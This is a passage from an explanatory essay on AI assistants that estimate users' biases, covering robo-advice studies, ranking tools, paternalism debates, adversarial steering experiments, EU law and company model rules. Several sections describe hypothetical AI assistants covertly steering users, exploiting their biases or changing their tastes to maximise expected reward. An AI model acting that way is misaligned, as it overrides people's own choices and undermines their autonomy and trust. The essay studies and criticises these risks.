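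A more recent study suggests that investors can pass their biases on to the software. In May 2026 research summarised in Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY*, Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman analysed 3,141 conversations from early 2024 in which an AI adviser recommended 4,535 portfolios. The more an investor intervened, the worse the portfolio performed relative to its risk. Each extra message was associated with a 2.1% lower *Sharpe ratio*, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by how much the portfolio's value fluctuates, and naming a particular share with a 9.5% lower ratio.

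Within a conversation, the last portfolio consistently did worse than the first. Investors had steered the AI towards shares that had recently risen and towards fewer shares overall. The portfolios they chose to buy also had lower Sharpe ratios than the ones they ignored.

Moss and colleagues attribute this to familiar biases, and the pattern fits. But the portfolios did worse because they were riskier, not because they earned less, and some of these investors may have wanted more risk. The AI had no model of its users' biases that could have helped it distinguish bias from a preference for risk, or prompted it to ask them. A trial comparing this adviser with one that asked users whether they wanted the extra risk would be more informative than further records of the same kind.

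### Showing people their own contradictions

Some tools let the person decide whether an inconsistency is a mistake. *Interactive Explainable Ranking* (CHI 2026) describes one that Chao Zhang and Abe Davis at Cornell University built for ranking options. The user ranks the options, lists their criteria, and gives each criterion a weight. The tool then shows where the ranking and the weights conflict.

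For example, suppose someone choosing a car gives price a weight of 50%, reliability 30% and fuel economy 20%, and scores two cars out of ten:

| Car | Price | Reliability | Fuel economy | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Red | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.1 |

If they rank the red car first, the tool flags the conflict. They could change the ranking, decide that reliability matters more than they had said, or recognise that they like red and add colour as a criterion. Weighting reliability at 60% and each of the other criteria at 20% would put the red car ahead by 7.0 to 6.6.

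Earlier ranking tools often prevented conflicts between a user's ranking and weights by calculating the ranking from the weights. Zhang and Davis's tool lets users edit the two separately, so a conflict can help them notice something they left out. The tool can also use an AI's guesses to speed up the sorting, but a person checks each ordering decision.

The evidence is still limited. In an experiment where the same people used this tool and a traditional one, some differences were statistically significant, but Zhang and Davis don't consider them conclusive because the sample was small. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial que detecta contradicciones entre lo que las personas dicen* (2026) describes two case studies. In one, four people ranked short films and said the tool helped them move from emotional reactions to reasons. In the other, four teaching assistants used it to grade ten student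 projects, and their scores agreed with one another and with the projects' earlier grades.

The grading study can't show that AI helped, because the AI features were switched off to comply with privacy rules, according to the CHI 2026 map. Agreement with the old grades also doesn't show that the new ones were better. The result suggests that people can grade consistently with the tool, which would be useful in a large course. A larger trial would need to compare the tool's users with people using an ordinary marking scheme.

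There is stronger evidence that people revise inconsistent choices when they see the inconsistency. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about retirement investments, then showed them which choices conflicted with standard principles of rational choice and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all the principles.

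This procedure identifies errors from each person's own answers and lets the person decide what to do about them. But students may have revised their answers partly because a researcher had pointed to a conflict. The study also can't show that anyone would end up with a better pension, because the choices were hypothetical and someone can choose consistently but still save too little.

### Which links researchers have tested in people

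For an inferred bias to improve a decision, an assistant has to detect an error, find its cause, choose help that suits the cause, and get the person to use that help. The planning tutor carried out most of these steps with real people, and its benefits lasted a day and partly transferred. However, it worked in games where the aims were known and the players had to reveal much of their thinking. The reordering experiment tested whether estimating a bias can lead to a better judgement, and the hiring experiment tested whether predicting an error can lead to better-targeted advice.

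The heart-attack and bail studies detected errors in consequential decisions but didn't test a correction. Robo-advice changed real investments without first estimating a bias. None of these studies compared help based on a person's own estimated bias with the same help based on a group's average bias. That comparison would show whether estimating each person's biases is worthwhile. The closest attempt, Buçinca and colleagues' program for adapting AI support to each user, gave little evidence that the adaptation made people more accurate.

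## Who decides what counts as a mistake, and can the estimate be used against the person?

The planning tutor could show players which clicks were poor because its designers had set the rewards. No one sets the rewards for everyday choices such as what to have for lunch, and a person's behaviour can't settle what they want, so someone has to choose a standard for calling a choice a mistake. Making the estimate is also risky, because anyone who can predict a person's errors can try to cause them.

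### Three standards for a mistake

When the person who set out for a vegan restaurant stops for a doughnut, most of the assistants described so far would count the stop as a mistake if it conflicts with the person's *considered aims*. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes these as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, though it accepts that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

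But what a person wants on reflection at breakfast may differ from what they want outside the shop. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues that rational people should add up their well-being over time, with some discounting because they might die before a later reward. He acknowledges that this treats someone today and the same person next year as one self. Someone who sees their future self as a stranger might not accept that ignoring that self's health is a mistake. Sunstein adds that too much patience has downsides, so the breakfast plan isn't automatically the right one.

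The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a stricter standard, based only on choices. Roughly,

x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available

One approach, as Bernheim describes it, defines welfare directly by choice, without asking about well-being or underlying objectives. Under this approach, if someone always takes a fresh doughnut over a stale one, the fresh one is better for them. But if they choose the restaurant at breakfast and the doughnut outside the shop, neither is better than the other, and stopping for the doughnut isn't a mistake.

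The economist can use the standard to judge more cases by first setting aside choices that rest on misinformation or misunderstanding. Suppose the person stopped only because they wrongly believed that the doughnut was vegan. Without that choice, only the choice of the restaurant remains, so the stop counts as a mistake. Temptation alone wouldn't be a reason to set a choice aside, because a tempted person may know exactly what they are eating and how they will feel afterwards.

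Under *ecological rationality*, an approach associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, how good a habit is depends on how well it suits the environment in which the person uses it. Suppose lunch at the restaurant is worth 10 to the person, but the restaurant is full on 40% of days, and on those days they get no lunch. The doughnut is worth 7 and is always available. Walking on is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so eating at the first opportunity is a good habit, even though it looks like weakness on a day when the restaurant has a table. If the restaurant is full on only 10% of days, walking on is worth 9 on average, and the habit makes the person worse off.

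| Standard | When the stop is a mistake | What the assistant has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Considered aims | The person would reject it on reflection | What they want when they think calmly |
| Misunderstanding | They had a relevant fact wrong | What they believed |
| Fit with the environment | The habit leaves them worse off over many trips | How the habit usually turns out |

An assistant can use different standards for different kinds of help. Correcting a false belief about the doughnut needs the least justification, since the person would probably welcome the correction. Calling a well-informed choice a mistake needs more justification, and the assistant should at least ask the person what they want first. The ecological standard helps check the user model, because an apparent bias may be a sensible response to something the model leaves out.

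### The state of mind behind a choice

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many algorithms serve people poorly because they predict behaviour when their designers want to know what people prefer or believe. They call this an *inversion problem* and compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long an echo takes to return, and the crew needs physics to turn that time into a distance. Similarly, they argue, designers need psychology to infer preferences from clicks and purchases.

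Their invented example is a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to control it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags run out and starts ordering large ones. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, also argue that algorithms trained on biased behaviour fail to reflect what users prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook that provides some evidence of this. The algorithm that orders people's feeds ranked posts lower if they came from friends of a different race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even after the auditors controlled for how much users were interested in the posts. Users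 said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice people make more carefully, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

These results fit the idea that quick clicks can reflect habits people don't endorse. But people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they prefer posts from their own group, so the survey answers aren't a perfect record of what people want on reflection either. Kleinberg and colleagues also accept that automatic choices can be better than deliberate ones if the environment is fairly predictable and people have had enough practice in it.

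They suggest comparing quick signals, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. A company could also survey a small group of users about what they regret, then apply the results to similar people. The inference doesn't have to be perfect to help. Search engines improved once their designers accounted for people clicking on the top results partly because they are at the top.

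### Sunstein's case for paternalistic AI

In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein describes three responses to the evidence that people make systematic mistakes. Coercive paternalists favour mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists favour *nudges*, such as reminders and automatic enrolment, which leave people free to choose otherwise. Antipaternalists think the evidence doesn't justify either.

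Sunstein proposes *choice engines*, tools that use people's answers about their situation and preferences to recommend what to choose. He thinks AI could personalize these tools, which matters because help aimed at everyone often affects the wrong people. Calorie labels and graphic warnings on sugary drinks both seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. The average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the graphic warnings. An AI that could identify who needs help could be used to help only those people.

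His main example is buying a car. In a study he cites, buyers gave $1 of future fuel costs the same weight as $0.16 to $0.39 of the purchase price. At that rate, a car that saves $3,000 in fuel (after ordinary discounting) would seem to save only $480 to $1,170, and many buyers would therefore refuse to pay an extra $1,500 for it. A choice engine could show them the full cost, or rank the car that is cheaper to run as the best for them.

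But Sunstein also cites studies finding that buyers responded to changes in fuel prices and that clear information about fuel economy didn't change what they bought. The informed buyers may have been impatient or cared more about a car's size and performance. If the choice engine assumes impatience, it will treat some buyers' preference for big cars as a mistake and try to correct it.

Sunstein would allow interventions of different strengths. A mild choice engine for pensions offers a menu of suitable plans. A moderate one adds extra clicks or an "are you sure?" prompt before someone picks a plan with high fees, and a strong one blocks the plan. He generally favours giving people a lot of freedom because they care about different things. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that personalised choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity while helping them overcome their biases.

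### Replies to Sunstein

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even a choice engine with an opt-out steers people towards choices they wouldn't have made on their own. An earlier Sunstein paper, *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* (2014), partly answers this by arguing that requiring people to choose for themselves can also override what they want, because some would prefer not to choose. That is a good reply when someone asks an assistant to pick their lunch, but a weaker one when an employer has enrolled someone in a pension plan without asking.

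The essay *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing* argues that people could also lose their autonomy gradually, through recommendations that each seem harmless. If so, checking whether a person could have refused each suggestion would miss the problem. For example, an assistant that always suggests the restaurant may be right every time and still leave its user with little practice at deciding where to eat.

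Another objection is that the people who design the correction can also be wrong. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book on liberalism, finds a tension between letting the state work out what is good for people and letting people find out for themselves by experimenting. Someone who tries a doughnut for lunch may learn something about their tastes that no record of their earlier lunches could have revealed.

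Sunstein accepts much of this. He warns that choice engines may rely on crude information such as age and income, that AI has its own biases, and that designers may care more about people's money than about their welfare. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, and it wrote one that began and ended with remarks about ethics.

AI models may also be easy to steer. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes an experiment in which AI agents played a game designed for people, with one option set as the default, suggested or highlighted. If shopping assistants respond the same way, a retailer could steer an assistant that is supposed to protect its user from the retailer's influence.

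### Open correction, hidden steering and teaching

Suppose an assistant has good evidence that someone regrets stopping for doughnuts. It could tell them so and suggest another street, secretly remove the doughnut shop from their map, or help them practise planning lunch before they get hungry.

Open correction lets the person check the assistant's reasons and reject them. The assistant also learns from a rejection that it may have misunderstood. But openness may not be enough for people with strong temptations, as the evidence on calorie labels suggests.

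Hidden steering might change behaviour more. Exaggerating an AI's confidence improved people's answers in the experiments described earlier. But someone who doesn't know that the shop is missing from their map can't object, so the assistant won't find out if it was wrong. Once they discover what happened, they may also stop trusting the rest of the map, including the accurate parts.

Teaching takes more of the person's time, but the benefit can continue when the assistant isn't there. The planning tutor's lessons still helped a day later, although players sometimes used them in situations they didn't fit. Teaching therefore seems best for decisions that people make often, such as what to eat, and less useful for rare ones, such as buying a house.

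Open correction is the best default for most other decisions. Removing the shop from the map is easiest to justify when the person has asked the assistant to do it, just as the owner of the pantry chose to buy small bags. The person then knows about the steering, even if they don't notice it at lunchtime.

### Experiments that steered people's choices

Someone with different aims could use the same knowledge of a person's habits to make that person's choices worse. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this on people recruited online. They trained a neural network to imitate how people had played simple games. They then trained a second program to influence the network's choices, and tested that program on new people.

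| Task | People | Program's aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose repeatedly between two squares, which sometimes give rewards | 157 | Make people prefer one square | They chose it 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 139 | Cause errors | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the order was random |
| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | 209 | Earn as much as possible as the partner | Earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |
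| The same investment game | 155 | Make both sides' earnings equal | Significantly smaller gap than with random repayments |

In the squares task, the program had to make the same number of rewards available on each square, so it could control only when they were available. In the key-pressing task, it could change the order of the shapes but not the number of each kind.

Steering worked better when the program was trained on a good model of people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program to steer a standard learning algorithm instead of the imitation of people. When they tried that program on the imitation, the imitation chose the target square only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the program trained to steer it. Neither program had a list of known biases. The patterns useful for steering were somewhere in the network that had learned to predict people's choices, so a company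 could exploit a bias without naming it.

The experiments are better evidence that people can be steered than that they can be seriously harmed. Both squares offered the same number of rewards, so people who came to prefer one didn't necessarily lose anything. The key-pressing program caused about two extra errors in 350 trials, and it used the same strategy for everyone without observing their responses. The program that maximised its own earnings in the investment game is the clearest example of using a model of people for someone else's benefit, but the participants were playing for small sums. Another program used the same method to aim for equal earnings, which gave a fairer result.

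CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, called for proper governance of such systems. Dezfouli said the research was theoretical but its implications were "potentially quite staggering". The measured effects alone don't support such a strong description, but an app that observes someone's choices every day and controls what they see next has many more chances to influence them than these short games did.

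Outsiders might be able to detect some of this steering. *Attractor Inversion* analyses how programs like these influence people in the squares and key-pressing tasks, and proposes a way to audit whether a system's rewards covertly steer its users. An auditor would presumably need the company's records of which rewards it offered and when.

### What counts as manipulation?

De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with a highly accurate model of its user might find ways to weaken the user's control, for example by exploiting their biases. This could happen even if the designers meant well, because an assistant that treats its own judgment as better than the user's could exploit any bias that makes people accept its suggestions.

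In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann offer a definition that could help to detect this. Under their definition, an AI *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret:

regret = value of the best thing the AI could have done − value of what it did

Both values depend on how the person reacts, but both are calculated with the person's own reward function. Suppose the restaurant is worth 24 to someone and a doughnut is worth 12. An advertisement that reaches them at their weakest moment leads them to buy the doughnut. A reminder would have led them to the restaurant, so the regret is 12. The definition treats the purchase as a departure from the person's aims instead of evidence of new ones, whereas an advertiser might conclude from the sale that the person loves doughnuts.

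Besides depending on a reward function that is difficult to know, the definition has two large gaps. First, it has no neutral starting point, so an assistant that says nothing while the person walks to the doughnut shop also produces a regret of 12 and counts as overriding them. Second, an assistant that tricks the person into going to the restaurant produces no regret, so it doesn't count as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

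They also show why an assistant that tries to maximise a person's expected reward might override them. Suppose it could change someone's tastes to ones that are very easy to satisfy. It gives a 1% probability that the new tastes would be what the person truly wants, in which case satisfying them would be worth 300. Otherwise the change would reduce the value of the person's life, by their actual aims, from 10 to 8 (all these figures are invented):

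Leave the person alone: 10

Change their tastes: 0.01 × 300 + 0.99 × 8 = 10.9

The assistant would change the person's tastes even though it is 99% sure that this is bad for them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the person chooses imperfectly, the assistant has a simpler reason to take over, because it could pursue the person's aims better than they do. An assistant therefore needs some limit on its methods as well as a good estimate of what people want.

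### Legal and company rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, limits both methods and results. It bans an AI system from manipulating people if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
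- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

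The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Under the guidelines, a company can break the rules without intending to cause harm, and the harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Small harms that build up over time can count too. The bans don't cover ordinary, lawful persuasion.

These thresholds are high. An advertiser who uses someone's estimated impatience to sell them one doughnut is very unlikely to cause significant harm. A gambling app that times its offers for when it predicts a user's self-control will be weakest could well cause such harm, but a regulator would still have to show that the technique was manipulative and that it changed the user's decision. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might not help, because impatience isn't one of the vulnerabilities it lists. A well-off, healthy adult who discounts the future steeply would have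 to rely on the general ban.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

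The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit the company's models from steering users to serve the model's own agenda, including by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts. If a request seems to conflict with a user's longer-term goals, the model should generally point this out and then respect the user's decision, which is close to the open correction described above.

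These company rules restrict methods, so they would also apply to an assistant that tricks someone into eating a healthy lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition would allow that trick. But training a model to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that it will. The rules also cover only the company's own models, so they don't stop another business from using a separate program to estimate its customers' biases and decide what to show them.

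### Consent, disclosure and a right to correct the estimate

Consent works best when it covers how data will be used as well as its collection. Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments agreed to take part, and an ethics committee approved the study, but the program still influenced their choices. Someone who lets an assistant estimate their impatience so that it can remind them about lunch hasn't agreed to let a bakery use that estimate. A useful consent form would state what the assistant may do with the estimate and who else may see it.

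Consent can also help settle what counts as a mistake. A person could ask the assistant at breakfast to remind them of their plan if they head for the doughnut shop. The assistant is then applying a standard the person chose. They should be able to cancel the arrangement, but it is harder to say how easy that should be outside the shop, since making it very easy would defeat the purpose.

Disclosure lets people know that a system is using an estimate of their biases, and it lets journalists and regulators look for abuse. It probably does less to protect people at the moment of choice. Someone who knows that an advertiser timed a doughnut offer for their weakest moment won't find the doughnut less tempting, and the people who are most tempted may benefit least from disclosure.

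If people had a right to correct the estimate, they could give the assistant information that their behaviour can't provide. In the earlier example, after one trip, the assistant put the odds that someone had given in to temptation at 6 to 1 (86%). Suppose the person looks at their profile and replies that they wanted doughnuts all along. If 95% of people who wanted doughnuts would say this, and 30% of people who gave in to temptation would too, the odds fall to 6 × 0.30/0.95, or about 1.9 to 1 (65%).

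The assistant might still believe that the person is making excuses, but that doesn't justify ignoring them. A correction can be weak evidence about why someone stopped for a doughnut and still be a clear instruction about how they want the assistant to treat them. For ordinary decisions such as lunch, the assistant should follow that instruction. A right to correct the estimate would also help people wrongly labelled as biased, but only if the company shows them the estimate in words they can understand, because few people could tell whether a γ of 0.8 is correct.

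### Could staged failures be acceptable?

Biechy and colleagues simulated staged failures as a test for confirmation bias, but they oppose using them on real people. They are surely right about ordinary use. A person who acts on a staged failure may leave a good doctor or sell a good investment, and they can't consent to a deception they don't know about.

Researchers sometimes deceive people to study their mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists reviewed a series of X-rays, the last with a picture of a gorilla added. A large share of them didn't see it. The false image revealed a limit on attention without affecting anyone's treatment.

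Staged failures could also be acceptable in a practice session with no real stakes, if people agree beforehand that some results may be false and learn afterwards which ones were. The warning might weaken the test, because participants could dismiss as staged a failure they would take seriously in real life. An investor might also behave differently with pretend money.

An assistant can often learn about a bias without lying. For example, De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip assistant could suggest a good museum far from the route to find out whether a person refuses to consider distant sights. The suggestion is honest, and the person might enjoy the museum.
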